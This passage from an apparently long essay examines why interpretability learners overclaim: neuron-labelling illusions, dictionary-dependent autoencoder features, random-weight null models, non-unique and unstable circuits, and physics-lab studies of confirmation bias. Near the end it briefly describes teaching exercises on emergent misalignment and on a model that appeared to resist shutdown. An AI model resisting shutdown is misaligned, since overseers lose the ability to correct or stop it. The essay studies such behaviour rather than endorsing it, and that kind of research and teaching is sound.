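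Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentence furthest along a direction tends to have similar sentences close behind it, and the top ten look alike. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets. Finally, people are quick to see patterns, though one annotator found an average of 0.56 per set and another found 1.6.

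Some directions do have a meaning that holds across datasets, so it would be an underclaim to conclude that the neurons meant nothing. The same study divided each dataset into five bands by activation and counted common words in each band. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, across the bands in all four datasets, which would almost never happen if the bands were in random order. But ten top sentences from one dataset are a bad way to find such a meaning.

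The study covers one older model, mainly its last layer, and uses one vector per sentence, whereas most current work looks at single tokens. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its neuron labels are less exposed to the illusion, partly because every set of top prompts came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. It acknowledges that a neuron might still reach its maximum in only one kind of text. Mixing datasets therefore helps only if the top examples are also mixed, which a learner can check by noting where each one came from.

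### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many learners start with a sparse autoencoder's features instead. The autoencoder approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and nearly all the z values are zero for any one input. Each pair of z and d is a feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active features low. The person who trains the autoencoder chooses m, the number of features in its dictionary.

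That choice affects which features are available to name. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) explains why with a simple example. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the second solution because it is sparser, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. A learner who found the "blue square" feature might claim that the network has a unit for blue squares.

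Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smallest autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

Large dictionaries had the opposite problem, because many of their features combined several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature autoencoder. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that responded to scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared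 with 20% for guessing.

The parts aren't final units either, since the second autoencoder also had a particular dictionary size, 2,304, and captured only about 55% of the variation in the directions. A student can fairly report that an autoencoder of a stated size has a feature that is active on mentions of Einstein, but "GPT-2 has an Einstein feature" is a claim about the model that an autoencoder of another size might not support.

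### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods are open to the same kind of error. It recommends also running the whole analysis on a null model, such as the same network with random weights. If the analysis produces an equally good explanation for the null model, the original explanation can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

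The paper's demonstration uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, it averages the activations over each sentence, splits the averages into principal components, and tests whether each component correlates with the sentiment of the review. Some components pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, even though this BERT has never been trained.

The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. Suppose a learner tests 50 components in each of 12 layers, or 600 in all, and none has any real relation to sentiment. Each test still has a 5% chance of passing, so the expected number of false positives is

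600 × 0.05 = 30

If a learner plots the 600 results and highlights the 30 that passed, the figure will appear to show many findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the 600 tests, giving about 0.00008, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 passes the original threshold, but the corrected one requires about 0.23. The same problem arises when searching GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, where about seven would pass at the 0.05 level by chance.

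*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* omits the correction on purpose and doesn't expect its correlations to survive one, so it calls this the easy case. In the harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. To detect them, the paper compares a probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on B random copies and calculates

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

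where k is the number of random copies that do at least as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The number of tests matters here too. A learner who tests all 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction needs p to be about 0.004 or less, which takes at least 239 random copies.

Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Probes on a random network probably work because the network still gives each word its own fixed vector. The average of these vectors over a review retains some information about which words occurred, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with a bad review.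 Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which assign each word a fixed random label, also rely on each word having its own vector.

A student shouldn't conclude from this that BERT hasn't learned sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and a test with one probe and 1,000 sentences could miss a real difference. The comparison lets students ask how much training has added rather than whether the information is decodable.

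What a comparison shows depends on the null model. To test whether Pythia-160m represents where places are, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The random layers lowered that figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, leaving the trained model clearly ahead by the last layers. If guessing had been the baseline, the last layer would have been credited with geographic information that was mostly present in the word vectors.

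Saliency methods for images also need this check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised the networks' weights and found that the saliency maps could still look plausible. A viewer who sees a dog's outline highlighted may accept the map even though the outline comes from the photograph.

### Readable features from random transformers

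In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the random-weights check on autoencoder features. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a large language model wrote a label for each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly. The language model then read other passages with some words marked, and used the label to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. If it can do this well, the label is a good guide to when the feature is active.

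In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped. In the smallest, the random networks did relatively worse. Labels can make a random network's features sound meaningful. One such feature was active on the word "tasks", and its label described nouns for responsibilities or jobs, often in a professional context. Another was labelled as people or entities with authority over something, but it had picked out the letters "Stark", and its top examples were Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Labels for the trained model could also be too broad. One referred to economic growth, progress and improvement, but the feature's three strongest examples all contained the phrase "Economic Development".

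Random weights can preserve this much structure because language is already sparse, in that any passage contains only a few of the many possible words. If an activation is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z, which records what is present, is the same, so an autoencoder can still find it. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result this explanation accounts for. Their control supports the general idea, because the label scores fell to near chance when they gave every occurrence of a word, such as "tasks", a new random vector.

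Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different words. In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different words while still matching their labels. These features are better candidates for something the network learned. An average label score doesn't distinguish them, because a feature for "tasks" can score as well as one for a more abstract idea.

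In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. On Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.88 for label quality, against 0.90 for a normal one. It also did about as well at editing facts. They conclude that the usual measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

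This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A vector of length 1 at that limit has a learned part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the results were more mixed. The share of variation that one type of autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another type's score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But picking the single best feature for detecting a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, worked as well with frozen random directions as with learned ones, at 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a learner who searches a large dictionary for a "deception feature" and finds one has run into the multiple-comparisons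 problem again.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the true directions either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, most of them rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried reconstructed about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

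### More than one perfect circuit

A null model can show that an explanation is too easy to obtain. Even when an explanation passes that test, others may fit the trained network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this with networks small enough to try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this, for example

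(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

Both give the same answers, but only the first calculates "a and b" as an intermediate step. Someone explaining the network has to say which calculation it performs and where.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in a network with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They found an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates that agreed with the activations, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

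The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

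These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since a circuit and the same circuit with one idle connection can both count as perfect. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest circuits still left more than one. It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs (plus some noise in this experiment), so matching all of its answers is far easier than matching a language model on varied text. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, though those layers had only three units each.

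When several circuits reproduce a network's answers, the right experiment can sometimes show which one is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with the kind of redundancy that hides the Name Movers' contribution. A network copies its input x into two units, a and b, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only a reproduces every answer, and so does one with only b. They are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But if the experimenter sets a to 1 while x is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only b predicts 0. Setting b to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only a, so only the circuit with both units remains. In a large network, it is hard to know which of the many possible interventions would distinguish the candidates.

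### Circuits that change with the data

A language model has too many possible circuits to try them all, so researchers use algorithms that estimate how much each connection matters, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the connections that score highest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how stable the resulting circuits are. They used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three tasks: the Mary and John task, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year with a later one.

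They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Their main test was the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, so that some prompts occur several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times, searching for a circuit each time. They also tried new prompts from the same source and paraphrased prompts. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

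| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An overlap of 0.561 means two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14 of them. A student who publishes a diagram from one run should expect roughly six of its 20 connections to change in the next. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the study didn't paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement.

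The search settings mattered even more. On the years task, in the instruction-tuned version of Llama, two reasonable choices of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that had only three in common. On the Mary and John task, two other choices gave circuits that shared a single connection. But all of this model's circuits for that task were poor, with errors of 0.69 or more, so their disagreement isn't evidence that many good explanations exist. The circuits for the years task are more troubling, because most had errors of about 0.2 and still differed widely.

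Some of the variation is real. When Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the effects of connections exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With the faster approximation that researchers normally use, it varied by more than its average size. Small changes in the scores then push connections above or below the cut-off. The Jaccard index counts all connections equally, so a core of important connections could stay the same while less important ones change.

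Circuits may be unstable just because there were too few prompts or the approximation was noisy, as the study notes, so instability doesn't prove that the network has several equally good explanations. An algorithm can also return the same circuit every time while other circuits fit equally well, so a stable circuit isn't necessarily the only explanation. The study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. None of the three averages in the table reaches 0.8.

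### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures that people often group together as fragility. The distinction matters because each failure needs a different remedy.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random starting point or uncorrected tests | 30 false positives in 600 tests | More data, repeated runs, a correction for the number of tests |
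| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly | Linear probes for black and white pieces in Othello-GPT | A different type of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | 85 perfect circuits for XOR | Experiments on which the explanations disagree, or a report of all that remain |
| A measure that doesn't match the claim | The experiment measured something other than what the conclusion is about | Probe accuracy as evidence that a model uses the information | A different experiment or a weaker claim |

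One result can have more than one of these problems. In the random BERT case, failing to correct for the number of tests is an estimation error, and taking a correlation or a probe's accuracy as a sign that the network processes sentiment is a mismatch. The correction would fix only the estimation error.

Students are most likely to collect more data, since that is the standard advice in statistics. More prompts will stabilise a noisy circuit, but they won't help a student choose between unit a and unit b in the example with two copies, because both circuits give the right answer on every possible prompt. The student has to intervene on the units or admit that the evidence doesn't favour either circuit.

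### Useful without being unique

It may not matter that an explanation isn't unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes for an autoencoder and using whichever suits the task. A feature that reliably detects mentions of Einstein can be used for that purpose even though a smaller dictionary would have split it up.

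This seems right as far as it goes, and it lets a student present a useful circuit without showing that it is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts work meant to generate hypotheses from its demands, so a learner can name a feature after seeing ten examples, as long as the name is treated as a guess to test later.

An explanation's usefulness still has to be tested separately, preferably against a null model. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, editing facts with frozen random directions worked well enough that a learner without the comparison might have taken the score as proof of meaningful features. Explanations that are equally good for one purpose may also not be equally good for another. In the network with two copies of its input, the circuit with only *a* predicts every answer correctly, but someone who relied on it and removed *a* to switch the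 behaviour off would find that nothing had changed.

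## Why guided exercises encourage overclaiming

A learner can follow every step of an exercise correctly and still overclaim, because the steps end in a measurement that the learner then has to put into words. Guided exercises probably make some overclaims easier to make, but there is little direct evidence of this. A limited literature search found no study that counted how often interpretability students overclaim, so any rate would be a guess.

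### Studies of beginners

The closest evidence comes from *PatchLens*, which describes a browser tool for the logit lens and activation patching. Before building it, the researchers watched thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a machine-learning research background, work through a notebook on the logit lens and then apply it to their own questions. Nine of the ten who completed that part found signs of something interesting. One student prompted the model with "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high at several points before the last layer, where the top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

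The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model's general behaviour, and did not claim that the model holds a stereotype about pilots. When the researchers asked participants what they would want from a tool, several described a way to test whether the model uses what the logit lens displays. These beginners were fairly cautious, though philosophy students may be unusually alert to weak inferences.

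After using the notebook, some participants became more confident that they could explain how a model produces text, and others became less confident. Those whose confidence fell had started out the most confident, which the researchers interpreted as recalibration. With so few participants, it could also be regression to the mean, since anyone who starts near the top of a scale has more room to go down.

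Some participants said that they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the facilitators, not because of anything in its output. This trust may be justified, but it doesn't change with the evidence, so it doesn't help them judge a particular result.

In a larger trial of the finished tool, the researchers randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a transformer. The comparison of what the two groups knew afterwards was inconclusive, but 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The knowledge test was multiple choice, which is a poor way to find out whether someone would overstate what a successful patch shows.

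Research in computing education has a similar gap. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) collected explanations of language models from 162 first-year students at a Finnish university, before and after a structured homework task on how a small model changes during training. It aimed to describe the kinds of explanation students give, not to check whether their claims went beyond what they had observed. To understand overclaiming, we have to rely on how exercises are built and on studies of students in other subjects.

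### How an exercise is made

ARENA's exercises on indirect object identification, superposition and function vectors began as replications. Their main author started from something that already worked, usually a demonstration notebook with clear output, and reproduced most of the core results over one intense weekend per topic. The author then turned the finished notebook into exercises. This is a sensible way to teach students to code an experiment, but it removes much of what they would need to judge the result.

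The learner meets a task on which the method is already known to work. PatchLens has the same policy for its guided activities, where the developers check every prompt in advance so that each technique clearly succeeds the first time. To see what this does to the evidence, suppose a learner wonders whether activation patching gives clear answers on 90% of tasks or on only 20%, and then completes five exercises that all end in clear answers. By Bayes' rule,

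new odds = old odds × P(five successes | 90%) / P(five successes | 20%)

If the author had picked the five tasks at random, the ratio would be 0.9⁵ / 0.2⁵, or about 1,800, and the learner could be nearly certain that patching usually works. But the author picked tasks on which patching was known to work, so five successes were guaranteed whether or not it usually works. The ratio is therefore 1, and the learner's odds should not change, though few people will feel that way after five successes in a row.

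Some methods never become exercises. ARENA's author left out causal tracing mainly because it was no longer a very active research area. It also seemed unsatisfying to implement, because it required rigour and careful execution of an exact algorithm, and contained few new ideas. The author also mentioned Redwood Research's long study of a model that checks brackets, which suggests that the method was really causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, and checking whether the behaviour survives. If so, the curriculum left out a technique designed to test explanations, although it has since added exercises on failure.

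Learners also make few of the choices that shape the result. Each ARENA exercise tests one idea, and the material starts with the simplest version of a technique. By the time learners write a patching function, someone else has usually decided which prompts to compare, where to patch and how to score the output. If there were 12 possible layers, 3 metrics and 2 ways of altering the prompt, there would be 72 possible analyses, and a learner who ran only the recommended one wouldn't know whether the other 71 led to the same conclusion. Zhang and Nanda's experiments showed that such analyses may well lead to different conclusions.

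Turning a notebook into exercises can also discourage overclaiming. In the notebook behind ARENA's superposition exercises, a plotting function calculated how much of a dimension each feature occupies. ARENA's version makes that calculation a separate exercise, so that learners have to understand a number they might otherwise have read off a chart.

Guided exercises mostly leave out failed attempts. When ARENA's author got stuck during a replication, the solution often became a hint. The hint saves learners time, but it doesn't show them how many plausible ideas the author tried before finding one that worked. Someone who has seen only the successful route can easily conclude that the first sensible experiment usually gives the answer.

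Guided exercises typically give feedback only on the learner's code. The learner completes a function, and a test compares its output with the correct numbers. The test will catch a patch at the wrong position, but it doesn't check the learner's interpretation, so they may pass every test and then write "this head stores the name". PatchLens includes a box for free-text notes in its guided activities, but the learner can move on whatever they write there.

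Finally, ARENA's author recommends ending each section with a satisfying result, ideally a plot or some language model output rather than just a passed test. This helps motivation, but it also means that learners stop when the result looks most convincing, before trying other prompts or a random control. For the indirect-object exercises, the author reproduced a bar chart from Wang and colleagues' paper. A learner who gets the same bars has good evidence that their code works, but may feel that they have confirmed the whole account of the circuit.

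The evidence above doesn't prove that these features cause overclaims. None of the studies compared learners who saw failed attempts with learners who didn't, or sessions that ended on a plot with sessions that ended on an unexplained result.

### Physics labs and the expected answer

Physics educators have studied a similar problem directly. In a traditional first-year lab, students follow set steps to confirm a law from their lectures. Stein, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Confirming what we know*, looked at what students did in a lab with a different purpose, where the instructors wanted them to follow the data. The 107 groups, from two research universities and a community college, tested whether a pendulum's period depends on how far it swings. They had the textbook formula

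T = 2π√(ℓ/g)

where T is the period, ℓ is the length of the pendulum and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The size of the swing doesn't appear in the formula, but that is only an approximation for small swings. Multiplying by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the starting angle in radians, gives a more accurate period. By this correction, a pendulum released at 20° takes about 0.6% longer to swing than one released at 10°. Careful students could measure a difference of this kind, and 40 of the groups did.

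The students compared their two sets of timings with a test statistic. A value below 1 meant they couldn't tell the two sets apart, a value above 3 meant they could, and anything in between was unclear. Stein and colleagues searched the lab notes for questionable research practices and found at least one in about 30% of groups, with some groups showing more than one kind.

| What the notes contained | Share of groups (%) | Example |
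|---|---|---|
| Unjustified interpretation | 20 | Blaming a high test statistic on an error without saying where it came from |
| Subjective interpretation | 12 | Describing disagreement with the formula as a concern |
| An aim to prove or disprove the formula | 8 | Trying to make the two periods more similar |
| Data manipulation | 3 | Designing a second experiment to make the uncertainty larger |

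Only three groups manipulated their data, including one that increased its standard errors tenfold because it liked the resulting low test statistics. A much more common fault was judging the experiment by whether it gave the expected answer. One group, for example, decided that its method must be inaccurate because the test statistic was high.

Of the groups with questionable practices, 70% showed only an intention to confirm the formula and another 20% showed mixed aims. The coding partly guarantees this pattern, because an explicit aim to prove the formula counted as a questionable practice by itself. The groups' conclusions are more informative. Groups with confirmatory practices obtained similar test statistics to groups with no questionable practices, but were less likely to reject the formula when their data contradicted it. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation,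 and that the notes contain only what students chose to write down. The rate of questionable practices also differed significantly between two semesters at the same institution, which they attribute to teaching rather than to the students.

In a follow-up using surveys, interviews and video, Smith, Stein and Holmes (2020) found that students overwhelmingly expected labs to confirm what they already knew, and that their earlier labs had mostly done so. The video suggested that questionable practices were more common than the written notes had indicated. They occurred even when instructors told students that confirmation was not the goal. Smith and colleagues suggest that aiming to confirm a result may do more harm than a high degree of structure. If so, the known answer in a guided exercise matters more than the set steps.

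Phillips, Sundstrom and colleagues (2021) show in *Not engaging with problems in the lab* how strong the expectation can be. They recorded 19 students, in seven groups, comparing the motion of a thrown beach ball with two models. The first includes only gravity, so the ball's acceleration is 9.8 m/s² throughout. The second adds air drag, which makes the acceleration greater than 9.8 on the way up and less than 9.8 on the way down. But a beach ball is also buoyant enough in air that the measured acceleration is below 9.8 in both directions, so neither model fits. Four groups noticed the discrepancy and tried to make sense of it, and three did not.

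One of the three measured 6.79 m/s² and at first decided that this was close enough to the drag model's prediction. When a student from another group later asked what they had found, a member correctly replied that the result ruled out both models. As soon as the visitor left, the group began discussing how to get the number closer to 9.8, and it eventually concluded that the gravity-only model was probably the best estimate. The teaching assistant had spent more time with this group than with any other and had repeatedly urged its members to consider what the data ruled out. The class had even started with an activity on confirmation bias.

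Another of the three groups was more concerned with finishing. Its members discussed the beach ball only in the last twelve minutes, and when one of them noticed an unanswered question, another pointed out that they had lost only a quarter of a point for a similar omission. Phillips and colleagues call this attitude "jumping through hoops". A student in a hurry could overclaim without any bias towards the expected result, simply by writing whatever sounds like an answer.

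The recordings come from one session with one assistant. The third group was silent for more than half its time, and about 40% of its speech was inaudible. The researchers also had to infer students' expectations from what they said. Still, the recordings show a group stating the right conclusion and then dropping it, which the lab notes couldn't show.

### When expecting an answer helps

Expecting a particular result can also make students more careful. In *Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab*, Descamps, Jeon and colleagues (2024) followed three students, whom they call Holly, Judy and Peter, as they timed a pendulum released at 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°. The period rose slightly with the angle. Holly and Peter believed it shouldn't, so they looked for faults in their apparatus. They considered friction and how they released the weight, and asked whether a faulty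 release would matter more at larger angles. They were right to ask this, because an error that was the same at every angle couldn't have produced a trend. Judy argued that the pattern was too strong to ignore.

When their graph showed a perfectly straight line, Holly announced that they had disproved Galileo's claim that a pendulum's period stays the same. Peter saw that the axis was wrong. Descamps and colleagues suspect that the spreadsheet had left out the periods and plotted the four angles against the numbers 1 to 4. We can't tell whether Peter would have caught the error if he hadn't expected a flat line, but a surprising result is at least a good reason to check the axes.

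The same expectation then misled the group. When their corrected graph still sloped, Peter zoomed out until the line looked flat, and the group reported that its data fitted Galileo's model. They openly showed the class both versions of the graph. The average periods at 10° and 40° differed by 0.042 seconds, with an uncertainty of about 0.04 seconds. The corrected formula predicts a difference of about 0.04 seconds for a pendulum with a period of about 1.3 seconds, so the students had measured the real effect, partly by luck given the uncertainty, and then dismissed it.

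An interpretability learner could do much the same by widening the colour scale on a heatmap until an inconvenient head fades into the background. But learners would troubleshoot too. Someone who expects a logit difference near 3.5 on the Mary and John prompts and gets 0.2 will look for a mistake in the code, and will probably find one.

### What carries over to interpretability

The physics studies make it plausible that learners judge an experiment by whether it reproduces the known answer, and that telling them not to isn't always enough. Descamps and colleagues cite a large survey in which 66% of students in first-year physics courses agreed that the main purpose of physics experiments is to confirm known results. Interpretability learners may well have taken such courses. In a replication exercise, they are right to expect to confirm a known result, because the exercise's author wants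 them to reach the published one.

*Instructing nontraditional physics labs* (2023) describes how students who believe the outcome is already fixed tend to rely on the instructor or the manual to learn what they have found. The same could easily happen in the TransformerLens notebook, where learners can look up each head's function in the published circuit.

The 30% figure does not carry over to guided interpretability exercises. It describes first-year students working for a grade, many of them with data that contradicted the formula they had been given. People who work through ARENA have often chosen to do so, and no one is marking their notes. More importantly, the physics labs measured how students respond when the data disagree with the expected answer. In a guided interpretability exercise the data usually agree, so learners have no temptation to distort them. They overclaim by treating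 the agreement as proof of the full explanation.

So the physics evidence applies most directly to replications that go wrong. If a notebook reports that a patch restores 75% of the gap and a learner gets 40%, the learner might find a bug, or might change the prompts until the number reaches 75% and not mention the change. Researchers could study this fairly easily by giving learners a notebook in which the published result doesn't hold on the supplied data, then reading what they write.

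### Practitioners, new researchers and AI assistants

People with machine learning experience overclaim too, as the wording of published papers suggests. *PatchLens* cites research in which practitioners who used interpretability tools at work trusted the output too much and applied it beyond what the methods supported. It also cites evidence that end users treat the highlighted regions of a saliency map as causes of the model's answer when the model doesn't rely on them. Most of this research concerns tools that score the importance of inputs, not probes or patching, and its participants weren't taking a course. But it does show that people can use a tool competently and still misread its output.

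Nanda has supervised about 50 junior researchers and draws on that experience in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, a 2025 call for applicants to a research training programme. Nanda distinguishes the daily work of coding and running experiments from conceptual skills, such as thinking of alternative explanations for a result and knowing when the evidence is strong enough. Nanda writes that the conceptual skills take much longer to learn because the feedback is poor, and sees lending them to newcomers as a large part of a supervisor's job.

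This is one mentor's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits how exercises are built. A learner finds out within seconds that an array has the wrong shape. They may never find out that a dull explanation would have fitted their plot equally well, such as the first feed-forward layer mattering on every input. Someone who has had hundreds of quick corrections to their code and none to their conclusions could reasonably feel more competent than they are. New researchers can also become convinced of an idea well before they have learned to recognise bad ones.

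AI assistants may widen this gap. Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use language models for coding and writing, but holds applicants responsible for the quality of the result. None of the studies described here measured how such help affects overclaiming. An assistant that fixes array shapes could leave learners more time to think about alternative explanations. But it could also write the interpretation, so that the learner never has to decide what the experiment showed.

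Famous exercises carry a further risk when learners ask an AI assistant to interpret their results. Any capable language model was probably trained on many descriptions of the Mary and John circuit. If a learner pastes in a plot, the assistant can give a fluent and mostly correct account of Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads, whether or not the plot supports it. The learner may then think the experiment showed something that actually came from the paper. On a new problem, the assistant has no such paper to draw on, but its explanation may sound just as confident.

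### The case for guided replication

Guided replication has strengths, and an open-ended exercise could easily be worse. *PatchLens* cites research on learning with simulations in which unguided exploration reliably did worse than guided versions. Its own philosophy students had little trouble asking questions and writing single prompts, but struggled to turn them into experiments that could support a general conclusion. One student produced more variations than they could read. Patching is even harder for beginners. A patch that changes nothing could mean that the activation doesn't matter, that the prompts were badly chosen, or that the tool is broken, and a learner who has never seen a patch work can't tell which.

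A known answer is especially useful for finding bugs. Suppose a learner's code patches the token just before the intended one, and the restored share of the gap comes out at 0.02. If the published value is 0.75, the learner will suspect the code. On a new problem, the learner might conclude from the same bug that the head plays no part, and write that up in good faith. Reproducing known results can therefore prevent false claims later.

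This protection works only for bugs that change the expected result, and only while the learner is still checking. People tend to stop checking once the plot looks right, so an error that produces the expected plot will go unnoticed. For example, Peter examined the axes of a graph that contradicted Galileo, but was less critical of the one that seemed to support Galileo.

It also matters that students learn the tools quickly. Applicants to Nanda's programme get about 12 hours, and at most 20, to make progress on a research problem of their choice. Anyone who had to spend that time learning how to read and replace activations would have little left for the problem. Once learners have the tools, they can start projects of a few days each, where nobody knows the answer and a mentor can ask what else might explain the result. In one of Nanda's recent groups, five of the eight participants had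 started with minimal experience of interpretability, and Nanda reports that they did very well. This suggests that research judgement can come after the technical basics, although the programme selects its participants from a large field, so it doesn't show that most beginners would do as well.

On this view, expecting a first exercise to teach doubt is a mistake. A learner who is still working out what a residual stream is can't usefully worry about whether a circuit is unique, and a page of warnings would probably only slow them down. It is better to let them see a method succeed and leave the hard questions until they have their own result to defend.

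I find this convincing about the order in which to teach things, but less convincing about how long to wait before teaching students to doubt their results. The students whom Smith and colleagues interviewed had learned from earlier labs to expect experiments to confirm what is already known, and they brought that expectation to a course designed to teach them otherwise. Someone who has completed a dozen interpretability exercises with clean results may bring a similar expectation to a first project. Many people who use free materials may also never do a supervised project, in which case nobody will question their conclusions unless the exercises prompt them to do it themselves.

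## Teaching students to match claims to evidence

Some interpretability courses now include experiments that fail and results with more than one explanation. A limited literature search found no trial that tested whether these exercises reduce overclaiming among interpretability students. The best evidence that teaching can help comes from a physics course where students spent months comparing data with models and deciding what to do when the two disagreed.

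### Exercises without a clean answer

ARENA's early 2026 release added exercises on how this kind of research goes wrong. One set is about emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly more generally. Learners try to steer such a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. One steering experiment fails, and learners have to find out what in the model caused this. Another set looks at a model that appeared to resist being shut down. Learners vary the test to see whether the behaviour has a more ordinary explanation, such as the model being confused.

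These exercises show learners failed steering experiments, which most notebooks leave out, but learners know from the start that the steering has failed. In their own projects, a failed experiment may well look like a success. A neat explanation of a failure also needs testing, because it is as easy to overclaim as any other explanation.

Northeastern's French-to-Chinese exercise is closer to that situation, because students get a striking plot and have to decide what it shows. The plot comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream partway through the layers instead of only at the end:

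logits(L) = W · x(L)

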